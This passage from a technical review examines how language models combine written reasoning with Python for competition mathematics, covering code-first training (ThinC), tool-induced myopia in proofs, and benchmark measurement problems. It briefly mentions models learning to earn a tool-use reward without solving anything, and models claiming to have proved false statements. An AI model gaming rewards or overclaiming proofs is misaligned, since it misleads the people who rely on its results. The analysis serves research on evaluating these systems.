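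Some groups have added rewards or penalties for how the model uses code. Li, Zou and Liu subtracted 0.5 from the reward of any attempt with code that failed to run. This did not improve accuracy, and they suspect it pushed the model towards simple programs that were unlikely to fail. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a system called THOR rewards successful execution at each step as well as the correct final answer. Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the reward when an attempt used more than six rounds. Cheng and colleagues added no reward for using tools, because its weight is hard to set and the model might learn to earn it without solving anything. Instead, they trained on olympiad-level problems, expecting that problems too hard to solve by written reasoning alone would give the model a reason to use code.

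Whether code runs without error is a poor measure of whether it is useful. Bai and colleagues examined 960 attempts at AIME problems by their trained model, and in 36.0% of the wrong attempts, every program had run without error. They also found that 39.4% of the correct attempts contained a program that failed, and suggest that error messages help by forcing the model to revise. But attempts in which all the code ran were correct about 49% of the time, compared with about 26% for attempts with at least one failure. This doesn't show that errors do harm, because harder problems may cause both the failed programs and the wrong answers.

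Models trained with rewards for final answers still checked their work. Xue and colleagues had correct solutions classified and found cross-checks in 86.0% of those by their own model and 82.4% of those by Feng and colleagues' model. Some of these checks may have caught errors and others may have changed nothing, but the reward is the same either way. To tell them apart during training, one would have to remove a program and its output, let the model finish the solution several times without them, and compare the success rates. Doing this for every block of code would multiply the computation needed for training, which already spends much of its time waiting for the interpreter.

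## The case that code should do the reasoning

Several groups have tried to remove redundant code by editing examples, filtering them or adjusting the reward. Hwang and colleagues instead blame the format, arguing that a model that can write words before every program will do some of the mathematics in those words, where no interpreter can correct it. In May 2026 they proposed ThinC ("Thinking in Code"), in which the model writes one short plan and then works only through programs.

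### Three faults of mixing words and code

Hwang and colleagues name three faults that they consider structural, meaning that they come from alternating words with code. The AIME problem about integers up to 100 of the form $a+b+ab$, whose answer is 70, can show all of them in miniature. (Hwang and colleagues number it 3; in Po-Shen Loh's *aime 2026I solutions* it is Problem 4.)

Post-hoc verification means reaching the answer in words and running code only to confirm it. The model derives 70 by factorising, then runs a double loop over $a$ and $b$, which also prints 70. The program could have solved the problem alone, but the model already had the answer when it ran the code.

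A copied error is more damaging. Suppose the model overlooks the prime 101, as in the miscount described earlier, and hands the last step to Python:

```python
primes = 25
prime_squares = 4
print(100 - primes - prime_squares)
```

This prints 71. The subtraction is right and there is no error message, so the model has a wrong answer that the interpreter's output seems to support.

In role overlap, words and code do the same job. For example, the model writes that it will let $a$ run from 1 to 100 and $b$ from $a+1$ to 100, compute $a+b+ab$, keep the value if it is at most 100, and count the different values. It then writes a program that repeats these steps line for line and gets the correct answer.

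Of the three faults, only the copied error directly produces a wrong answer. Role overlap wastes tokens, and whether a confirming run is wasteful is disputed. Hwang and colleagues call the faults recurring but mostly give examples rather than counts, so it is hard to say how much accuracy an interleaved model loses to each.

### One plan, then only programs

In their notation, an attempt in the code-first format is

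$$\tau = (q,\; t_1,\; c_1, o_1,\; c_2, o_2,\; \ldots,\; c_N, o_N,\; a).$$

The interleaved format has a thought $t_i$ before every program. The version here keeps only $t_1$, which should contain a strategy and no derivation. After each output $o_i$, the model must write either another program or the final answer.

Removing the text between programs is appealing because it prevents several bad habits. The model can no longer derive a result in text and then confirm it, do sums by hand, or describe the next loop before writing it. Hwang and colleagues also prefer code for reasoning because it works with formal symbols, as mathematics does. A variable in a program can stand for an unknown in the problem, and a line of code for a step in the calculation, which the computer then carries out exactly as written.

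There is some evidence against the argument that code is a better medium for reasoning than words, at least when writing code is separated from running it. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a model that wrote its reasoning as code and then simulated the code itself scored only 0.15 points higher than one that reasoned in words. Running the code gained 31.6 points. Any advantage of code-first reasoning therefore probably comes from running the code.

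To make training examples, Hwang and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a set of rules and three worked solutions, then had it attempt each problem once. They took the problems from two public collections, using only those in English with a positive whole number as the answer. They kept an attempt only if the answer was correct, it contained at least three programs, every program ran without an error, and the opening plan took up less than half of the tokens. This left 12,200 examples.

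The requirements on the number of programs and the length of the plan are there to enforce the format, and they are looser than they look. A complete written solution of the AIME problem takes about a hundred words. A teacher could put all of it in the plan, reach 70, run three programs that each print 70, and pass every filter. The rules even let the teacher "think freely before the first code block". (The worked solutions do set a stricter example, since all three start straight away with a program.)

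A more important rule tells the teacher to put its reasoning into comments, the lines of a program that the interpreter skips. The reasoning is therefore still in words, and it is checked no better than before. One of the worked solutions needs the area of the region $|x| + 3|y| \le 6$, a diamond with half-diagonals of 6 and 2. A comment works out the 6 and the 2, and the program then computes `2 * 6 * 2`. If the comment had arrived at 6 and 3, the program would have printed 36 instead of 24 without raising an error. Copied errors happen this way, and one could occur even in the prompt that demonstrates the format.

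The format used by Hwang and colleagues leaves less space for written arithmetic. A comment of one or two lines has room for fewer mistakes than a page of exploratory reasoning, but it can still contain them, so describing the intermediate values as "verified by construction" is too strong.

### Training in the new format

The group trained two Qwen3 models, first on the examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives their average accuracy on five benchmarks (three years of AIME, HMMT 2025 and BeyondAIME), with 16 attempts at each problem.

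| Model size | Python available, before training | After examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 29.8% | 18.1% | 42.8% |
| 4 billion | 62.6% | 48.1% | 78.1% |

Imitation training made both models considerably worse. Hwang and colleagues say they expected this, because the examples are meant to teach the format, and accuracy comes later. Reinforcement learning then added 29.9 points for the larger model and 24.6 for the smaller one.

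Training ran in three stages. For the first 280 steps, the models worked on the full set of about 17,000 problems, with up to 16,000 tokens and 20 code runs per attempt. For the next 120 steps, the group removed problems that the model already solved every time. After step 400, it doubled the token and code-run limits. The four-billion-parameter model rose from 63.5% to 88.3% on AIME 2024 without the collapse that affected many interleaved runs. Its solutions stayed between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens even after the limit increased, while the smaller model's solutions roughly doubled in length.

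Models trained on interleaved reasoning and code also lose accuracy after imitation and recover later. This happened with *ASTER*, which starts from the same four-billion-parameter model, and with Qwen3-8B when Payoungkhamdee and colleagues trained it on interleaved examples. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 37.9% to 27.3%, then rose to 59.2% after reinforcement learning. A 30-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore good evidence that models can learn the code-first format, but weak evidence that the format is better than interleaving. Settling that would require comparing the two formats under matched conditions.

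The trained model also outscored its teacher, which is about seven times its size and averaged 64.7%. However, the teacher had never trained for the format and was only following a prompt. Hwang and colleagues report no score for the teacher in ordinary interleaved form or in words alone. Those two scores would have been easy to get, and they would have shown how the format affects a strong model before any training in it.

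### Five programs for one problem

Hwang and colleagues present the attempt at the AIME problem described earlier, a short plan followed by five programs, as an example of a model reasoning in code.

The first program loops over pairs with $b > a$, stops the inner loop once the value exceeds 100, and prints 70. It includes a comment that the inner loop may stop too early.

The second program addresses that worry. In a comment, the model notes that for a fixed $a$ the value grows with $b$, so once it passes 100 it stays above 100. The program runs a slightly rearranged loop and prints 70 again, along with all 70 values. Hwang and colleagues present this as self-correction, but the first program was already correct, and the argument in the comment applies equally to it. That argument is the only mathematics in the attempt after the plan, and the model wrote it in English.

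The third program splits the 70 values into 48 odd and 22 even ones, which Hwang and colleagues describe as a test for off-by-one errors. It can't work as one, because the odd and even counts of any 70 whole numbers add up to 70, and the model had no expected split to compare with. The model could have worked out the expected odd count. If $n$ is odd, then $n+1$ is even, and among the even numbers from 2 to 100 only 2 and 4 have no suitable factorisation, so 48 of the 50 odd numbers must qualify.

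The fourth program counts again using the factorised form and gets the same result. The fifth collects the 30 numbers from 1 to 100 that are not in the list. This check can't fail either, because the list and its complement always total 100 numbers, whatever the list contains.

So three of the five programs are checks, and only one of them, the recount by factorisation, could have exposed a mistake. The second program is nearly a check too. The attempt closely resembles post-hoc verification, the first fault on the group's own list, except that code is now confirming code instead of a written derivation. That is still an improvement, since the 70 came from an actual search, but only the first few lines of code were necessary. Stronger models seem to check more in any format. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found verification in at least 96% of Qwen3-8B's answers with an interpreter, and weaker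 models checked less.

All five programs also depend on the same reading of the problem. If the plan had overlooked the word "distinct", the first program and the recount by factorisation would both have printed 74, and the complement would have had 26 members, so the checks would have confirmed a wrong answer.

The third and fifth printed programs use variables that only earlier programs define, so they would crash in the stateless sandbox that the teacher's rules describe. Either the group shortened the code for publication or the trained model's sandbox kept variables between programs.

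### Lines of code and printed answers

Two measurements support the claim that the trained model reasons in code. It writes an average of 349 lines of code per attempt, compared with 261 for Feng and colleagues' model, 102 for *ASTER* and 40 for a small model trained by the *CoRT* method. The final answer appears somewhere in the interpreter's output in 99.2% of its attempts, compared with 88.4% for Feng and colleagues' model and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent, an interleaved model with 14 billion parameters.

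The number of lines of code mostly reflects style. The code-first model makes 6.1 calls per attempt and *ASTER* makes 11.1, so a typical program has about 57 lines for the code-first model and nine for *ASTER*. In a stateless sandbox, programs also have to repeat imports and definitions, which inflates the total. In one of the teacher's worked solutions, two successive programs build the same grid of 10,000 cells with identical code. Comments may also add to the count, although they are written language rather than code.

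Hwang and colleagues interpret the 99.2% figure as showing that answers come from the interpreter and not from written reasoning. That would be expected from a model with hardly any written reasoning left, but the measure also counts other things, which complicates this interpretation.

The measure can't distinguish computing an answer from checking it, and it can misclassify attempts in both directions. One solution derives 70 in words and then runs the double loop to confirm it. This counts as grounded in code because 70 appears in the output, although the code was used only for post-hoc verification. In the interleaved attempt described earlier, the program printed "26 4" and the model did the subtraction in words. This counts as not grounded because 70 never appears in the output, even though the interpreter did the part that people get wrong.

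A model's answer can also match the interpreter's output by accident. The second program in the published attempt prints every qualifying value, including both 71 and 74. A model that ignored the program and answered 71 from a miscount of primes would still have its answer in the output. When contest answers are mostly small whole numbers, a program that prints long lists will produce some accidental matches. I would not expect many, but a model that prints more will get more of them.

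Grounded answers can also be wrong. The model's average accuracy is 78.1%, so at least a fifth of its attempts must have ended in a wrong answer that the interpreter had printed.

A better test would replace the printed results in finished attempts with altered numbers and check whether the final answer changes to match. If it does, the answer depended on the interpreter; otherwise it came from somewhere else, presumably the plan or the comments.

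### Values that are computed and wrong

Clean execution is also no guarantee that a program answers the right question. Liu and Xie (2026), in *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning*, constructed a neat example. Choose $n$ at random from 1 to 2023!, and ask for the probability that $n^n + 50$ and $n+1$ have no common factor. Since $n$ leaves the remainder $-1$ on division by $n+1$,

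$$\gcd(n^n+50,\; n+1) = \gcd\big(n+1,\; 50 + (-1)^n\big).$$

For even $n$ the second number is 51, and for odd $n$ it is 49. The even case requires that neither 3 nor 17 divides $n+1$, and the odd case that 7 does not. The probability is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{16}{17} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67 = \tfrac{265}{357} \approx 0.742.$$

A solver who forgets that the sign depends on $n$ uses 49 throughout and gets $\tfrac67 \approx 0.857$. The correct and faulty programs both run without an error, and each one's output matches its reported answer. Testing a case with a known result reveals the mistake. At $n = 2$, the greatest common factor of 54 and 3 is 3, but the faulty program computes the greatest common factor of 3 and 49, which is 1.

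The error is a single missing $(-1)^n$, which a model could make as easily in a comment as in a paragraph, and the code-first format does nothing to prevent or catch it. Liu and Xie propose splitting each problem into functions and testing each function against hidden cases during training. An intermediate value needs this kind of test to count as verified, because the test compares it with something the program did not produce. Writing the tests takes a lot of work, since a person or another model has to do it for every training problem.

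Their measurements show that code can run successfully and still give the wrong answer. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on examples that already had the required code structure, then tested it on 400 problems. Its code ran successfully 86% of the time, but its answer was right only 43.25% of the time, and only 32.25% of its solutions had both a right answer and code that passed every check. After reinforcement learning, 67.5% of its answers were right and 52.25% of its solutions met both conditions, so about 15 of every 100 solutions reached the right answer with something wrong in the code or its format.

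A study of school algebra isolates the step of turning a problem into a program. In *Representation Robustness Under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same problems as a story, as an equation and as an equation spelled out in words. In one story, a person travels out of town by bus at 20 miles an hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours in all, which gives the equation $x(\tfrac1{20} + \tfrac13) = 6$. The models had to reply with only an answer in one condition and only Python code in the other.

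Writing Python helped some models that had done badly when they gave only an answer. But accuracy still varied with the wording of the problem, and for Llama 3.3, the only open model tested, the gap between its best and worst wording grew when it had to write code. Every version had the same underlying equation, which an interpreter could solve equally well, so the variation came from how reliably the models turned the text into a correct program. Other failures shifted to code that crashed or broke the format rules.

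This doesn't test ThinC directly, because the models had no training in the format, got only one attempt at writing a program, and could not import libraries. The comparison with answers given without working also overstates the benefit of code. The result still suggests that translation is a separate source of error that exact execution does not fix, and a plan in words is the natural place to catch it.

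In the code-first format, the model plans before it has seen any results. The teacher's first worked solution shows what can go wrong after that. The task is to find the smallest $k$ such that every colouring of a 100 by 100 grid that uses no colour more than 104 times has a strip of $k$ cells in a row or column containing three colours. A program colours the grid in 10 by 10 blocks and correctly confirms that no strip of 11 cells contains three colours. For $k = 12$, another program checks that every rectangle with both sides at least 11 has more than 104 cells, which is obvious because $11 \times 11 = 121$. This rules out only colourings made of rectangles.

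The solution fills in the missing step with a claim in an earlier comment that if every strip has at most two colours, the colours must form solid blocks. That is false, since a row can alternate between red and blue. The solution still gives the expected answer, 12, and a filter for correct answers and clean execution would have kept it. The problem requires an argument that covers every possible colouring, which the solution's code does not provide.

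### Recovering from failed programs

One objection to code-first reasoning is that words help when a program fails. An interleaved model can reason about the error in writing and change its approach, whereas a code-first model has to go straight to the next program. Hwang and colleagues' most surprising evidence came from testing this objection. They took all attempts whose first $k$ programs had failed with an error and measured how many still reached the right answer.

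| Model | $k=1$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Code-first, 4 billion, examples only | 42.9% | 19.1% |
| Code-first, 4 billion, fully trained | 64–69% | 33.3% |
| *ASTER*, 4 billion, interleaved | 52.1% | 18.5% |
| rStar2-Agent, 14 billion, interleaved | 39.1% | 0% |

The fully trained code-first model recovered 64% to 69% of the time after one, two or three failures, 54.5% of the time after four, and least often after five. Its training examples contained no failed programs because the filters had removed them. The model trained only on these examples still did better than most of the interleaved ones, and reinforcement learning added at least 20 points for up to three failures. A model therefore does not seem to need words to debug, at least for the kinds of errors that arise here.

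It is harder to tell whether the code-first model is better at recovering, because each model's percentage covers only the attempts in which its own code failed. If a model's programs fail mostly on hard problems, its recovery rate will be low even if it debugs well. If they instead fail because of a missing import or a mistyped name, the failures are spread over easy and hard problems alike, and the rate will be close to the model's ordinary accuracy. A program of 57 lines has more room for such slips than one of nine, so the code-first model may have more failures that are easy to fix.

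The groups also shrink quickly as $k$ grows. The five benchmarks have 220 problems, so 16 attempts at each make 3,520. If one program in five failed, independently of the others, about 700 attempts would begin with a failure, 28 with three in a row and one with five. Real failures cluster on particular problems, so long runs of failures will be more common than this, but the last rates in such a series can still rest on very few cases. A rate of 33.3% could be one success in three, and 54.5% could be six in eleven, though larger counts would also give these rates.

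The sandbox may also have put some interleaved models at a disadvantage. Hwang and colleagues ran every model in the same environment. Li, Tang and colleagues trained the *CoRT* models in a stateful sandbox. If the shared sandbox was stateless, a *CoRT* model that relied on a definition from an earlier code block would get an error that its training sandbox would not have produced.

A fairer experiment would give every model the same problems, replace its first output with the same error message, and let it continue. Differences in recovery would then reflect how the models respond to an error rather than which errors they make.

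### Small models and whole-number answers

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that, because of limited computing power, they tested only models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and that they tested only on competition mathematics, apart from one science benchmark. Their training examples also have only positive whole numbers as answers, which narrows the evidence further. Such answers suit a program that counts or searches, because its output is the answer. If the answer is $\sqrt3$, a numerical search prints 1.7320508, and the model still has to recognise that number as $\sqrt3$. In the code-first format, it can do so only in a comment, in another program or in the final answer. SymPy can avoid this problem by keeping expressions exact, as in the worked solution about a triangle, where the area comes out as $5\sqrt3\,a^2/72$ before the last program substitutes the value of $a^2$.

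The science benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The code-first model averaged 66.5%, almost the same as its starting model's 66.3%, and *ASTER* averaged 63.4%. So training on mathematics in code did not damage the model's performance in science. Hwang and colleagues also point to a gain of 7.6 points over the starting model in the share of questions answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts. This is poor evidence of better reasoning, because random guessing on four-option questions would score 99% on that measure.

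Model size is the more serious gap. A much larger model makes fewer written arithmetic mistakes for the format to prevent, and it may lose more by giving up the freedom to think between programs. AIME can't show which effect is larger. The code-first model scored 86.0% on the 2026 exam, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 97.1% to 99.2% for three models with 501 to 975 billion parameters, which leaves a new format almost no room to improve them.

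No independent replication of ThinC appears to have been published between May and early December 2026. The paper said the code and models would be released soon, and without them another group would have to rebuild the 12,200 examples and repeat the training. Later work by Nath, by Liu and Xie, and by Tong, each with colleagues, tests related claims on other models, but none of it trains a larger model in the code-first format, which would be the most useful test of the argument.

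## The case that an interpreter weakens mathematical argument

Hwang and colleagues want models to do less of their mathematics in words, but Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, worry that models with Python already do too little of it that way. They find that an interpreter raises the number of correct answers but weakens the arguments behind them, even when every program runs as intended. If they are right, benchmarks that check only final answers miss this drawback.

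This fault has been called tool-induced myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what code can compute. The model lists cases instead of giving the proof the problem needs, treats a check of some cases as a guarantee for all of them, and may stop as soon as a program prints a plausible value. Using Python for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the derivation.

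Earlier error counts could not have revealed this, because they covered only wrong answers and myopia concerns solutions whose answer is right. For example, when Gou and colleagues sorted a sample of ToRA's failures in 2023, only 3% came from problems that need abstract reasoning and can't be turned into a program.

### A correct answer without its proof

One published example is a puzzle about a lame king, a chess piece that moves one cell in any direction except straight up or down. It starts in a corner of a 7 by 7 board and may not revisit a cell. The task is to find the largest number of cells it can visit.

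OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 43. To show that the king can't do better, it derived an inequality that proves only that a full tour needs at least seven moves. It then asserted that a "sharper" count gives 43. For the path itself, it pointed to a computer search or a hand-drawn zigzag.

A grading script would give o4-mini full marks without the missing argument, which is short. Every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells, so the king visits at most 21 cells there and at most 22 in the odd columns, for a total of at most 43. A search could find a path of 43 cells, but this argument shows why there is no path of 44.

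### Seven models with and without Python

To measure the fault, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. GPT-5 screened the candidates by judging whether code would help with each problem and whether code alone would solve it. About 86% of the problems that passed came from Omni-MATH, and all of those are rated at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty. The group used 1,000 problems for testing and kept the rest for training.

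They ran seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the test problems, once in text alone and once with the developer's own interpreter, which the model could call or ignore. They then took four measurements:

- **Accuracy:** the share of final answers that are correct.
- **Win rate:** GPT-5 compares the two solutions to a problem, scores each for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and algebra, and picks the better one.
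- **Missing steps:** the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out, again according to GPT-5.
- **Step-level score:** a small model trained on about 800,000 labelled steps of mathematical reasoning rates the steps of the solution.

The last three cover only problems with a correct final answer, because the group wanted to measure how a model reasons, not whether it succeeds. In the table, the figure without Python comes first. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the version with Python won.

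| Model | Accuracy (%) | Missing steps (%) | Win rate with Python (%) | Step-level score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 / 28.7 | 45.7 / 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 / 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 / 27.0 | 48.1 / 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 / 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 / 64.4 | 45.5 / 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 / 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 / 71.9 | 38.8 / 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 / 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 / 25.1 | 54.2 / 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 / 68.5 |
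| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 / 45.7 | 40.2 / 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 / 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 / 40.5 | 50.9 / 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 / 57.8 |
| Published average | 37.6 / 43.3 | 45.9 / 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 / 71.1 |

(The seven rows actually average 37.8% for accuracy and 46.2% for missing steps without Python, so both gaps are slightly smaller than the published averages suggest.)

The most consistent result is that all seven models leave out more reference steps when they have Python, though the increase ranges from 0.7 to 5 points. The abstract's claim that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often" is a ratio from GPT-4.1-mini, whose text-only version won 58.6% of comparisons, while the version with Python won 41.4%.

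### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini account for more than four fifths of the total gain in accuracy. They are also the two models whose solutions GPT-5, as judge, preferred when they were written with Python, though for o4-mini the preference is tiny. So GPT-5 did not judge the reasoning to be worse where Python improved accuracy most. But the step-level score of Claude Opus 4, which used Python the most, on 99.8% of problems, fell by 20 points, so two of the measures conflict for that model.

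GPT-4.1-mini had the worst win rate with Python, but it ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If its two versions were equally good whenever it ran no code, and the Python version lost every comparison when it did, the Python version would win half of the remaining 83.6%, or 41.8%. That is slightly more than the 41.4% it actually won. Unless GPT-4.1-mini used code much more often on the problems it got right, some of its losses must come from solutions that contain no code, which can't have relied too heavily on a program's output. Having a tool available may have changed how the model wrote, as it changed the accuracy of the untrained models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

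The choice of problems may also inflate the figure for missing steps. If each version's average covers only its own correct solutions, the version with Python is averaged over more problems, and probably harder ones. For o4-mini, the average would cover 64.4% of the test set with Python and 45.1% without. Harder problems tend to have longer reference solutions, with more steps to leave out. The measure also penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge.

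The judge, GPT-5, also selected the problems and was one of the seven models under test. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of language-model judges. That bias can't explain the gap here, since both solutions in each comparison come from the same model. But a judge biased towards full written explanations would favour the text-only version even if its reasoning was no sounder.

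PyMath could also understate the problem if GPT-5 judges code more leniently than human experts do. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of three smaller 2026 models with those of human experts on research-level proofs. The models agreed with the experts on 66.2% of written proofs but on only 54.2% of supporting code, which is no better than always giving the most common verdict. The experts were stricter in 37.5% of the verdicts on code.

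The step-level score is the weakest of the four measures. It ranks GPT-4.1-mini far above GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues note that such scoring models do poorly on the long, self-correcting solutions of reasoning models.

For o4-mini and GPT-5, the judge could also see only the final solution, because OpenAI doesn't publish the models' private reasoning. Either model might have worked out a derivation there and left it out of the solution. The results for these two models therefore describe the written argument, and a student or referee who reads only that argument faces a gap whether or not the model derived the missing step privately.

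### More calls and different errors

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also grouped the problems by how many times the model called Python: up to 3 times, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. With more calls, the text-only version generally won more often, and the Python version left out more steps and had a lower step-level score. A few of these trends reversed in the last group, which had few problems. Program complexity, measured by length and number of branches, did not correlate significantly with missing steps.

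This is the best evidence that the fault grows with use, but the model decides how often to call Python. It probably calls more often on problems where it has no good idea, and its written argument would be thin on those problems anyway. The text-only comparison partly controls for this, because both versions attempt the same problem. Fixing the number of calls in advance would control for it fully.

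The next analysis compared the kinds of error GPT-5 found in each version, using only problems that both versions answered correctly. The figures are changes in the error rate when the model has Python, averaged here over the seven models.

| Error type | Models in which it rose | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 7 of 7 | +3.1 |
| Assumption | 6 of 7 | +3.4 |
| Strategy ("creativity") | 4 of 7 | −1.3 |
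| Algebra and arithmetic | 3 of 7 | −2.4 |
| No error found | 2 of 7 | −2.1 |

Unjustified leaps and unproved assumptions became more common with Python, while arithmetic errors became less common on average. In Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' figures, strategy errors fell in three models, and by 9 points in Claude Opus 4, which doesn't support their claim that these errors increased in almost all cases. Claude Opus 4's algebra errors also fell by about 10 points with Python, which may be why the judge preferred that version.

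Finally, the group read ten solutions from each model themselves. They chose those with the most missing steps among solutions that had the right answer, had lost to the text-only version and had been flagged by the step-level model. They found myopia in 38 of the 70 (54.3%). Since they had picked the most suspicious solutions, the figure doesn't estimate how common myopia is. They also did not read a matching set of text-only solutions, which skip steps too. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues left the figure out of the abstract of the conference version, published in July 2026.

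Weaker models often marked the switch from argument to search with phrases such as "systematic checks show", whereas GPT-5 replaced a derivation with a program's output without comment.

### Two attempts at a remedy

For the simplest remedy, the group inserted one sentence after each problem, as though the model had written it, with instructions to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

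The other is preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of solutions to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 working with the inserted sentence. For the rejected ones, GPT-4.1 rewrote passages of the same solutions so that they leaned on the program's output and skipped steps, using phrases like "the computation suggests". Both solutions in a pair had the right answer, so the model couldn't learn from correctness. The group trained only GPT-4.1:

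| GPT-4.1 version | Accuracy | Missing steps | Win rate against text only | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24.6% | 48.1% | n/a | 88.6% |
| With Python | 27.0% | 49.9% | 45.6% | 85.9% |
| With Python and the inserted sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| With Python after preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

The inserted sentence raised the win rate by seven points but lost most of the accuracy gained from Python. Preference training did better on both measures. It solved only six more problems in 1,000 than ordinary Python use, which could easily be chance, but it raised the win rate by a large margin. Both remedies lowered the step-level score, the only measure that did not depend on GPT-5, below that of the untreated Python version.

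GPT-4.1 may have learned mainly to avoid certain phrases, since the training pairs differed mostly in wording. Nobody read the arguments again after training to check them, so it is unclear whether they were complete or only sounded more mathematical. Still, the results suggest that much of the fault is a habit that training can change, as people who favour teaching models to interleave reasoning and code better would expect.

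### A search that ends one case too early

Euler's polynomial $n^2+n+41$ is the classic example of why a search can mislead. Suppose a model has to decide whether its value is prime for every whole number $n \ge 0$, and it runs this program:

```python
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

The program checks $n$ from 0 to 39 and prints `True`. Forty successes in a row look convincing, and a myopic model would conclude that the claim holds. But at $n = 40$,

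$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 40\cdot 41 + 41 = 41^2 = 1681 .$$

Changing 40 to 41 in the program makes it print `False`. One line of algebra would also have found the exception, since $n^2 + n = n(n+1)$ is a multiple of 41 when $n = 40$.

A longer search does not always solve the problem. The numbers $n^{17}+9$ and $(n+1)^{17}+9$ have no common factor greater than 1 until $n$ reaches a 52-digit value, far beyond what a program could reach by trying values in order. Search is better at disproving claims, since a single counterexample is enough. It can also settle finite questions. If the problem asks how many $n$ from 0 to 99 make Euler's polynomial prime, a program can check all 100 values and find the answer, 86.

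An attempt by Claude Opus 4 shows the same risk on a smaller scale. The problem asks for a formula in $n$ about sets of $n$ points. The model reported that its constructions reached $2^{n-1}-n$ for $n = 2$, 3 and 4, then set out to verify the pattern further. Those values are 0, 1 and 4, which $(n-2)^2$ also gives. The two formulas first differ at $n = 5$, where they give 11 and 9.

A short argument is often enough to turn a search into a proof. In another published example, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash first reasoned in words. It considered only the case where the third pair contains the two largest numbers, and found one set, 6 to 11. Its program then found two more, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model wrote that the search "strongly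 suggests" there are no others.

Python had therefore corrected a faulty case analysis, but the solution still lacked a reason to stop searching. Let the six numbers be $n$ to $n+5$. The third product is at most $(n+4)(n+5)$, and the other two products add up to at least $n(n+3)+(n+1)(n+2)$. The second expression exceeds the first by

$$n^2 - 3n - 18 = (n-6)(n+3),$$

which is positive for $n > 6$. No solution can therefore start above 6, and a program that checks $n$ from 1 to 6 completes the proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count this solution as myopic, and reasonably so, but what it needed was one inequality. Removing the program would have left the model with a wrong answer.

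### Olympiad proofs in words alone

If access to Python can weaken a proof, it matters how well models write proofs without it, and in early 2025 they wrote them badly. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human experts graded full solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every model tested did poorly, including those with excellent scores on contests that grade only the final answer. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues adapted their four error types from this study.

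By July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result, with proofs in ordinary language. In an announcement that appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote that its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives the result less weight because the problems the systems solved were of medium difficulty, and Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated harder from the USA contest.

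*RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the first perfect score by an AI model, RedNote's dots-note-3.0. Two days later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that this model, working without tools, had also earned 42 points. Anthropic generated four proofs of each problem, and a panel of three other models accepted all 24. Human experts then graded one proof per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks.

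These results show that a strong model can write competition proofs without an interpreter. Anthropic gives no IMO score for Opus 5 with tools, so the results can't show whether an interpreter would have made the proofs worse.

More recent models may also be less likely to mistake a search for a proof. In BrokenArXiv, a benchmark from their MathArena project, Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove research-level claims known to be false. The models can use Python and SageMath, a mathematics package. On the August 2026 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. This is encouraging, but BrokenArXiv contains only false claims, so it can't detect an incomplete proof of a true one, and Dekoninck and colleagues did not report results without Python.

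### Replacing Python with a proof checker

Python's output says nothing about whether a finite check covers an infinite claim. A proof checker such as Lean does enforce this distinction. The model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. With Lean's mathematical library, the forty cases of Euler's polynomial become:

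```lean
theorem first_forty : ∀ n : ℕ, n < 40 → Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  intro n hn
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

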